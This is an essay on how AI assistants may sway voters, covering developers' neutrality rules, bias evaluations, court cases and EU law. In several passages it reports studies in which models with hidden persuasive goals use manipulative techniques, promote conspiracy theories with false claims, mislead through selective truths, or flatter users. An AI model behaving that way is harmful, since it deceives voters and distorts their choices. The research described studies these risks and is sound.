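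OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI said in March that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit request keeps any shift visible.

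OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A system message is a standing instruction that users normally don't see. The promise is valuable because one sentence in Grok's instructions produced most of its slant on abortion. But it doesn't cover slant that comes from training, or instructions written by other businesses that build on OpenAI's models.

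### Who gets to choose

A rule for how an AI assistant answers two million voters' questions about rent control is more like a broadcaster's editorial code than a neighbour's opinion, so people can reasonably ask who is entitled to write it. At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and a broad group of staff approves the final text. OpenAI says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. It is already partly in that position, because it sets a political default for hundreds of millions of people.

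OpenAI does consult the public. In one study, it compared people's rankings of possible answers with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying its Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Public agreement with the Spec is therefore weaker on politics, where the question of entitlement is most pressing.

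Both companies also have their own interests. One goal in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to protect the company's "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. Anthropic calls Claude central to its commercial success, and says that this success gives it more impact on "policy issues and industry norms". Governments have interests too, and a rule that satisfies the party in power isn't necessarily neutral. Fortune (2025) describes Anthropic as having to prove its political neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

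### Testing the answers

OpenAI tests for political bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with varying political slants, and scores the answers for five kinds of bias. It found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. The most common faults were expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully than the other, and using charged language that stirred up the user.

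The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* suggests that this problem is more like flattery than bias. The difference matters for the ballot measure because only bias, which pushes users in the same direction, is likely to change the result. If a developer combined flattery and bias in one score, the score could improve while the bias stayed the same.

Anthropic gives Claude pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Another model then grades whether the two answers are equally good. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. These scores depend partly on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and a GPT model disagreed about some pairs because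 Claude gave lower grades when both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments or better evidence. Even a small imbalance like this could be enough to move the 20,000 people in the example, so Claude, the stricter grader, is probably better for this purpose.

AI models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower marks for avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. All of these models are now old, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, quotes OpenAI as admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its rules. The policy to judge is therefore how a model actually behaves, since that is what voters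 encounter.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Testing only a model's answers can't show whether they change anyone's mind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in each of Britain, the United States and India. They measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how often people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

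Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after either chatting with the model for at least five exchanges or reading a set of information cards. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. The researchers told it to use specific manipulative techniques on one group, and told it not to deceive another group or invent facts. The cards were also one-sided, so the experiment compares the model with slanted reading rather than with a neutral source.

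Participants could then act on their views. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the others, they could put bonus money into an investment or a trial of a food supplement, or ask to see an adviser. Participants learned only afterwards that the organisations and products were fictitious.

On public policy, both versions of the model changed more opinions than the cards did and made people more willing to sign a petition. Neither had a significant effect on donations. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's existing preferences than the cards did. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer can't safely assume that results from one country apply elsewhere.

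Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and maligning other groups. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they gave the model only a goal. Yet the two versions changed people's policy opinions about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change toward the model's goal, and maligning other groups with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

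The 8.8% figure is troubling from a policy point of view because a business could give an assistant a harmless-sounding goal and get manipulative techniques in about one reply in 11 without asking for them. But every group that talked to the model got a version with a hidden goal, so the results don't show how it behaves by default. The eight techniques also don't include leaving out inconvenient facts, which is how the slanted answer about rent control works.

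Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that testing one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies. With roughly 1,100 people per condition in each subject area, they would also probably have missed differences much smaller than six points. A single session doesn't show what people pass on to their friends, how repeated weekly use affects them, or which people choose to ask.

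### Wrong answers about how to vote

Some election questions, such as when the polls close, have undisputed answers. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterms. In October, 14% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

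If 2 million people asked such questions and 14% of the answers were wrong, 280,000 people would get a wrong answer. Far fewer would miss their vote, because many would check the answer or notice the mistake, and the test questions may have been harder than the ones people usually ask. The errors might not favour either side, but a voter who turns up on the wrong day loses her vote whichever side she is on, and the developer can't defend the answer as one reasonable view among several. An assistant that sent everyone to the official election website would avoid most of these mistakes.

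The chatbots also recommended candidates, according to McQue, and no official website can settle whether a recommendation was right.

### Choosing a default

The most cautious default is for an assistant to keep its opinions to itself. When OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, the defaults included "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Voters lose little under this default if the assistant still explains what a ballot measure would do. Refusing to discuss the measure is much worse, because people will then rely on the ballot wording and the advertisements they have seen, which helps whichever side wrote the wording or has more money. OpenAI later took a similar view. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes the company as saying that refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda".

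A balanced answer gives voters more arguments to consider, but it helps the weaker case when the evidence is lopsided, and someone has to decide which views to include. Two sides may not be enough, since an answer that set tenants against landlords would leave out any tenants who oppose the measure because they think it is too weak.

An assistant that put accuracy first would report what the studies found, even if the findings pleased one side more. This seems right for factual claims, but accuracy can't settle how much a tenant's security should count against a landlord's income. The assistant's selection of facts could also be one-sided, and it would pass the developer's mistakes on to everyone who asked.

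Users might be happiest with an assistant that followed their own views. Badouard imagines French voters asking a chatbot on 18 April 2027, the day of the first round of the presidential election, who they should vote for in light of their past conversations. The answer might help someone work out which candidate shares her aims. But if the chatbot had kept agreeing with her in those conversations, as assistants can learn to do without anyone intending it, it would mostly be repeating her own opinions while appearing to be an outside authority. Two neighbours could also get incompatible accounts of the same measure.

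Variety between assistants would limit the damage that any one rule could do. Suppose two assistants lean opposite ways and each sways one asker in 100. If they share the 2 million askers equally, the effects cancel. If one has 1.5 million, it sways 15,000 people and its rival sways 5,000, for a net shift of 10,000. But nobody can count on opposite leanings, since the six models in DeliberationBench influenced people in much the same way. And if people choose the assistant that agrees with them, the result is much the same as if each assistant followed its users' views.

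The best default is probably for the assistant to be accurate about whatever people can check, describe disagreements about values in terms that each side would recognise as its own, and recommend a vote only to someone who asks. This is close to what both companies have written down. It would still steer people somewhat, as any answer would, and there is no neutral state of opinion to compare it with. A developer should therefore be ready to explain why its assistant's answer on a measure includes some arguments and leaves out others.

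### The user who wants a straight answer

Judging answers as a policy may seem to sacrifice the interests of the person asking. Suppose a low-paid tenant has ten minutes before the polls close and wants to know whether the measure would be good for her. A well-informed friend would tell her. If the assistant hedges because of the combined effect of its answers on two million people, it seems to treat her as a statistic. The loss also falls unevenly, because Christiano's professionals have knowledgeable friends to ask, while the tenant may have only the assistant.

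But a policy needn't be vague. A good one would be to tell anyone who asks how the measure would affect a person in the situation they describe. The assistant could tell the tenant that the measure would cap her rent increases but might make it harder to find another flat, and give a landlord an equally frank answer about his income. Since tenants and landlords would hear different things, the answers would not push everyone in the same direction.

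Recommendations are harder to defend. Suppose 200,000 of the 2 million askers explicitly request advice on how to vote, and one in ten changes her vote because of it. That is 20,000 changed votes, as many as the slanted answer produced. These voters asked for advice and know they got it, so they have much less to complain about. But if the assistant recommended Yes to all of them, other voters could still object that one company's judgment had moved so many votes. That objection would not apply if the tenant had asked whether to change jobs, because her decision would not bind other people the way a vote does.

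Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October Spec in which OpenAI says it wants the model to raise consequences a user may have overlooked, but warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines the user's agency. An assistant can follow this advice by telling the tenant frankly what the measure would do and letting her decide how much each effect matters.

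If she wanted a one-word answer, and the assistant would have given her the right one, she still loses a few of her ten minutes because of the rule. But a developer can't allow one-word answers only when they are right, because it doesn't know in advance when they will be.

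## Free speech objections

Many people would call it censorship if a government barred every AI assistant from recommending how to vote, though few will if Anthropic sets the same rule for its own assistant. Those who object could argue that open argument exposes error, that listeners have a right to judge for themselves, that nobody can trust an authority to say which persuasion is manipulation, and that most AI persuasion consists of information. Some of these objections bear on whether mass manipulation is wrong at all, and others only on whether the state should forbid it.

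### Whether open argument exposes error

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against suppressing opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an opinion a government suppresses may be true or partly true, and that even if it is false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. He dismissed the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution as a pleasant falsehood, but he thought we have no good reason to be confident in an opinion unless other people are free to attack it.

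Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes brought a similar idea into American law with his dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The defendants had thrown leaflets from a New York building to protest sending American troops to Russia, and some got 20 years in prison. Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He made an exception for emergencies in which waiting for time to correct bad advice would be immediately dangerous.

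In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to either promote or refute the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

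| Model | Rise in belief when promoting (points) | Fall in belief when refuting (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

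Except when the model was told to be accurate, truth had no consistent advantage over falsehood. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger than the arguments against it. But refuting the conspiracy produced more large changes of mind, moving 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for promoting it.

The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and hardly affected refutation. The rise was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, often arguing against it as it set out the facts. GPT-5.2 did much the same without any such instruction. It promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it was supposed to, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

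These results count against the idea that people can tell truth from error while they listen to one persuasive speaker. But Mill and Holmes imagined a speaker with opponents, and the corrections at the end of the experiments come closer to that situation. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

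A correction helps only the people who hear it. If a million people's belief rises by 13.6 points and a correction lowers it by 19.2, the correction must reach about 71% of them to return the average to where it began. A real opponent would also find it harder to be so convincing, because the correction in the experiment came immediately, with an announcement that the earlier speaker had lied. A false story released the night before an election leaves no time for a correction, so it may be the kind of emergency Holmes had in mind.

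Mill's defenders can find more support in what people said they would share. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points after participants heard a refutation. When the models were instructed to promote the theory, the proportion rose by less than nine points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, and fell by 21 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories instead. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe, in which case falsehoods would spread less easily than the changes in private belief suggest.

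### What a market rewards

Later judges and writers turned Holmes's remark into the "marketplace of ideas". In *Citizen Knowledge*, Herzog (2024) argues that this metaphor fails. She uses the tobacco industry as one example of how interested parties distort public knowledge. Evidence linking smoking to lung cancer began to accumulate by the 1940s, but the industry funded the few scientists who doubted the link and took advantage of journalists' habit of reporting both sides. The truth did come out, as Mill might have hoped, but these tactics delayed regulation for decades, while a great many people smoked.

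Markets are good at supplying what people will pay for, which may not be the truth. Someone who buys a bad toaster soon discovers the defect, but someone who accepts a comforting falsehood about tariffs may never suffer any consequences. The industry could also afford to keep supplying doubt for as long as doing so was profitable.

Herzog holds that different fields need different rules. A court excludes hearsay and a scientific journal rejects papers with faulty statistics, and neither is censoring anyone. This shows that restrictions can help people find the truth. But a scientist whose paper the journal rejects can still post it online. A law that covered all public argument would leave her nowhere to publish it, so it would need a much stronger justification.

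### Listeners who judge for themselves

Another argument for free speech would hold even if false beliefs usually won out over true ones. In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that autonomous people regard themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe, and so could not accept a state that banned speech to protect them from false beliefs. He concluded that the state may not justify a restriction by the false beliefs listeners would form, or by the harm they would do because the speaker convinced them it was worth doing. On this principle, the state could not ban an argument on the ground that it had misled voters.

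The argument is powerful when the listener is weighing reasons, but much weaker when someone has prevented her from doing so. A person talking to Kalla's hidden persuader could not take its purpose into account because she did not know it had one. Scanlon himself came to think the principle was too broad, partly because it seemed to rule out laws against deceptive advertising. In 1979 he gave more weight to listeners' interest in good conditions for forming their beliefs, and manipulation can damage those conditions.

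The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn thought listeners matter because they vote. In *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948), he compared a democracy to a town meeting. The citizens have to decide, so nobody may keep an idea from them on the grounds that it is unwise or dangerous. Not everyone needs to speak, as long as everything worth saying gets said. If twenty members of a party agree on an argument and one of them reads it out, the others have no right to read it out again.

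Meiklejohn's theory therefore protects ideas more than the amount of speech. The investors in the water company example could argue for a sale as forcefully as they liked, but they would have no right to repeat the argument hundreds of times under hundreds of false names. Removing the duplicates would not deprive voters of any idea. The theory is difficult to apply to the internet because it has no equivalent of a town meeting's moderator, whom everybody accepts.

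### Who applies the label

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Harris, denounced the video and later signed two laws against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). This account comes from *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, who say he had labelled the video as parody.

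In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California pointed out that one of the laws at issue covered deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's prospects, but not equally deceptive content likely to help them. Politicians will more easily see manipulation in an attack on an ally than in flattery of one. The philosophical definitions of manipulation offer little protection against this bias. Under Klenk's definition, much ordinary campaigning is manipulative, so an official who enforced it could nearly always find something to charge an opponent with.

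This objection is strong against a general ban on manipulation but weaker against narrow rules, because a court can establish who paid for an account or what time the polls close without a theory of manipulation.

AI systems persuade largely by supplying facts, so a law that stopped them would keep some voters from learning true and useful things. But GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracies when it had to be accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, or misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out the context that would explain a suspicious fact. Proving that every sentence was true therefore wouldn't clear a speaker of manipulation, but to punish her, officials would have to decide which other true sentences she should have included.

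### Cheap replies and concentrated power

Defenders of free speech can add that counterspeech (answering bad speech with more speech) now costs as little as the speech it answers. A campaign that finds a thousand chatbots spreading a rumour can deploy a thousand to rebut it, and the experiments suggest that such rebuttals work. But they can work only if people listen to them. In the first experiment, people found the AI that promoted the conspiracy more informative and more collaborative than the one that refuted it, so someone free to choose between the two might well choose the one that misleads.

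The defenders also reply that a remedy may concentrate power over opinion more than the problem does. GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracy theories is mostly welcome, but some conspiracies are real, as Watergate was. If a law required every assistant to behave this way, the officials who enforced it could decide which accusations against the government an assistant may support. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that treating AI output as speech is clearly better than letting the government determine what AI may say.

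But power over assistants is already concentrated in the companies that build them, and leaving them alone does nothing to spread it.

 

Users can avoid a company's rule, unlike a government's, by switching to a rival, though this helps less if all the rivals lean the same way. Requiring developers to publish how their assistants behave would reduce the companies' power without giving officials control over the answers.

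### Wrongs the law may have to leave alone

Towards the end of his chapter on free discussion, Mill condemned people who suppress facts or misrepresent their opponents' views, but he thought the law should not interfere, partly because people so often do these things in good faith. Similarly, a husband who lies about an affair wrongs his wife, but few people think the law should punish him.

The law may also forbid persuasion that wrongs nobody. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld a Tennessee law against campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. The ban applied to honest and dishonest leaflets alike.

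A critic can believe that a campaign wronged millions of voters and still oppose a law against it. A campaigner who wins in court on free speech grounds has shown that the state may not punish her, but not that she did nothing wrong to the people she deceived.

### Platforms after *Moody*

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies, so Facebook may delete a post that Congress could not ban. Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could moderate posts. The platforms' trade association argued that choosing which posts to show is a form of speech.

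On 1 July 2024, all nine justices in *Moody v. NetChoice* agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not analysed the laws properly. According to News/Media Alliance's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*, Justice Elena Kagan's opinion also treated platforms' choices about their feeds as protected editorial control. She added that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. A law requiring assistants to give both sides of every ballot measure equal space could fail for that reason, if courts treat an assistant's answers as its developer's speech.

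Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the First Amendment protects an algorithm that carries out a human decision, such as removing posts that promote a candidate. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials* reports that she and three other justices questioned whether this protection extends to material that AI curates. If it doesn't, the law could protect a platform that deliberately slants its feed more than one whose software learned the same slant from clicks, even though the deliberate slant seems morally worse.

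In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose declined to block a California law on "addictive feeds". The law requires parental consent before children can use personalised feeds and limits their use to an hour a day by default. Masnick (2026), a fierce critic of the ruling, summarises it as protecting the right to block speech but not the right to recommend it. The ruling is preliminary and concerns children, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat political feeds for adults.

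### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as WUFT (2025) reports. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive that output.

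The judge therefore left open whether chatbot output is speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed by treating the app as a product for that purpose. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeal court will review her decision. OpenAI has since invoked the First Amendment in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

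Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if they express a human being's intention to communicate. They cited an earlier case in which the court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free speech rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The comparison is weak when a developer has deliberately trained a model to treat political questions in a certain way, because the developer's choices are human.

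Who or what is speaking matters less under Scanlon's and Meiklejohn's theories, because a voter can learn about a tax bill from an account that no person wrote. But a company that relies on its users' right to receive information has weak grounds for objecting to a law that requires it to tell those users its chatbot is trying to persuade them.

### Election deepfakes

Kohls and other satirists challenged AB 2839, the California law that banned certain deceptive election content and let anyone who received it sue. Because the law regulated speech based on its content, Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

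California met the first requirement. Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections, and mentioned the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and urged people in New Hampshire not to vote. But the state had not shown that milder measures, such as fact-checking, public education or existing defamation laws, would fail. Mendez also rejected the state's argument that intent to "deceive and manipulate" was enough to remove protection. He relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court protected a man's lie about winning the Medal of Honor.

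The law allowed labeled parody, but Mendez found that the label could fill the whole screen and "would kill the joke". He cited evidence about X's Community Notes and Grok as an example of counterspeech that already works at scale. But Tsirtsis and colleagues found that Grok's explanations of posts about abortion were slanted, mostly because of one sentence in its instructions. Relying on such tools for counterspeech gives the companies that run them more influence over public debate.

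A companion law, AB 2655, required platforms to remove election deepfakes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down on different grounds, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026.

Courts have also ruled against other states' laws. In *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii struck down a law that imposed criminal penalties for recklessly distributing deceptive election media. One challenger wanted to post an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor and refused to label it. In September 2026, a federal judge blocked Montana's law on undisclosed AI in political advertisements (Charles, 2026, *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law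 Against AI Deepfakes*). That dispute involved campaign material showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons (KTVQ, 2026, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*).

Minnesota can still enforce its ban on political deepfakes while a lawsuit against it proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused on procedural grounds to suspend the ban, because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask.

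Mendez suggested narrower laws that might survive, such as one limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or one limited to speech that actually intimidates voters. The first would cover the phone calls telling minority voters that their polling places had closed, though not an assistant that gives two million people accurate but one-sided answers about rent control.

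## What election and platform law recognises

Suppose the rent control measure from the earlier example goes to a referendum in an EU country. As before, the assistant's slightly one-sided answers switch the votes of one in 100 people who ask about it, moving the margin by 40,000 votes towards Yes. Yes wins by 30,000. Nobody at the company wanted either side to win or knew that the answers were slanted.

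The slant decided the referendum, but the company probably didn't break any law. Some rules apply only if particular people were seriously harmed, and others only if there was a certain purpose, a payment or a breach of campaign rules. The main EU rules differ in what they protect and what an authority has to show.

| EU rule | What it protects | Who enforces it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
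| AI Act: ban on manipulative systems | Individuals and groups of people | National authorities or the Commission's AI Office | A manipulative technique, distorted decisions and likely significant harm |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | The right to vote and democracy, in the entry on elections | The same authorities, from December 2027 | A system meant to influence votes, without the required precautions |
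| AI Act: most powerful models | Society as a whole | The Commission | Failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
| Digital Services Act | Public debate and elections, among other things | Mainly the Commission | A very large platform's failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk |
| Political advertising regulation | Open and fair political debate | National authorities | Political advertising that breaks the rules on disclosure, targeting or foreign sponsors |

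### The ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, another person or a group.

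*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets these words. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

The company's lack of intent would not be a complete defence. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act covers unintended effects and harm to groups because of amendments from the European Parliament. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn good ratings from people, which is roughly how GPT-4o learned to flatter its users. However, the guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

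Showing that every answer was accurate would not be a complete defence either. The guidelines draw on EU consumer law, under which true information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions.

The ban would probably not cover the assistant because its influence is so small. The guidelines require a substantial impact, and authorities normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. The average person who asked the assistant voted as she would have anyway.

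The requirement of significant harm is an even bigger obstacle. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and say that broader societal harms may compound these. The number of people affected helps determine whether a harm is significant, but "the individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". A similar rule would excuse Glover's bandits, who take one bean from each plate, because taking a single bean does no one significant harm.

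A landlord who loses a fifth of his income to rent control might have a stronger case, because the ban covers harm to people who never used the system. But he would still have to show that the assistant appreciably impaired voters' judgment. A court would probably also hesitate to treat the ordinary effects of a voter-approved law as the kind of harm the ban is meant to prevent, especially since his tenants gained what he lost. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls "significant harm" ambiguous, so a court could read it more generously than the Commission does.

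The Commission has a reason for reading the ban narrowly. Companies that break it face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such a fine would be harsh for a slant that the company could hardly have detected.

Any voter with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to the authorities, even if the assistant never affected her. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises assistants whose maker also trained the underlying model. The Council of the European Union (2026) says the latest amendments clarify the office's role. But a voter's right to complain doesn't reduce what the authority has to show.

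### Systems meant to influence votes

The AI Act lets companies sell systems it classes as high-risk only if they take precautions, which Tsirtsis and colleagues list as managing risks, testing for bias, keeping technical records and making human oversight possible. According to the European Union's *Recital 62* (2024), the high-risk category should include systems "intended to be used" to influence how people vote or the result of an election or referendum. The recital gives protecting democracy as a reason, so this part of the Act does not depend on harm to anyone's health or finances.

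A chatbot that a party builds to win over voters would be high-risk, but software that only plans routes for the party's canvassers would not, because voters never see its output. The rent control assistant would not be high-risk either, because its maker sells it as a general assistant.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that secretly wanted Yes to win might therefore avoid this category by not mentioning elections, though the ban on manipulation could still apply. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the Act could potentially apply if research established that such systems influence votes. That seems doubtful for the high-risk category, because evidence that a system influences votes does not show what its provider intended. International IDEA's *Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the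 World* recommends interpreting the list to include systems designed to influence elections, but the assistant's designers had no such aim.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. The French presidential election of April 2027 will therefore take place before a party's persuasive chatbot has to meet any of the high-risk requirements.

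### Risks to society as a whole

Companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they do. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must examine, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

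The Code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This comes closer to manipulation at scale than the ban does, because it doesn't require serious harm to any one person. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone is pursuing a goal, so a company could carefully test whether its model helps propagandists and never check whether its ordinary answers about rent control are balanced.

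Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slanted text counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, because the examples they consider involve illegal, false or discriminatory content and disinformation. But a recital they quote also mentions harmful bias that poses risks to communities or societies, which gives the Commission some room to disagree. The Commission has been able to fine AI companies under the Act since August 2026.

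The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, goes further in protecting the democratic process. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must investigate and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can act against a platform that neglects these duties without identifying a voter who was harmed or showing that an election result changed.

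A standalone assistant has these duties only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. X already has them, so they can be applied more easily to its button for explaining posts. Even in X's case, Tsirtsis and colleagues think it is unclear whether judges would accept a slant as a systemic risk until research links it to effects on debate or voting. Such research is difficult because detecting a one-point effect on opinion can take tens of thousands of participants.

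The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the DSA. The breaches were misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. These are much easier to prove than damage to public debate, although access to data may eventually help researchers measure that damage. In December 2024, after the annulled vote in Romania, the Commission had opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks.

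### Paid political messages

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets rules for political advertising, most of which have applied since October 2025. Advertisements must disclose their sponsors. EUbusiness notes that advertisers may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions. In the three months before a vote, companies may not provide advertising services to sponsors from outside the EU.

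PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* gives the definition of political advertising that negotiators agreed on. It covers messages by or for political actors, and messages "liable and designed to influence" a vote or a law. The advertising is normally paid for, though a party's in-house work can also count.

If the investors in the water company example had hired an agency to write as ordinary neighbours, this regulation would probably apply to them. It would also apply to the assistant in the rent control case if a landlords' association had paid for favourable answers. But nobody paid for the assistant's slant or designed it to influence the vote.

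Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising in the EU. As a result, campaigns depend more on unpaid posts, which are harder to regulate, and voters may rely more on AI assistants for political information.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He received 22.94% of the vote, or more than two million votes (European Court of Human Rights, *Călin Georgescu v. Romania*). Romania's Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president declassified intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election on its own initiative (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024).

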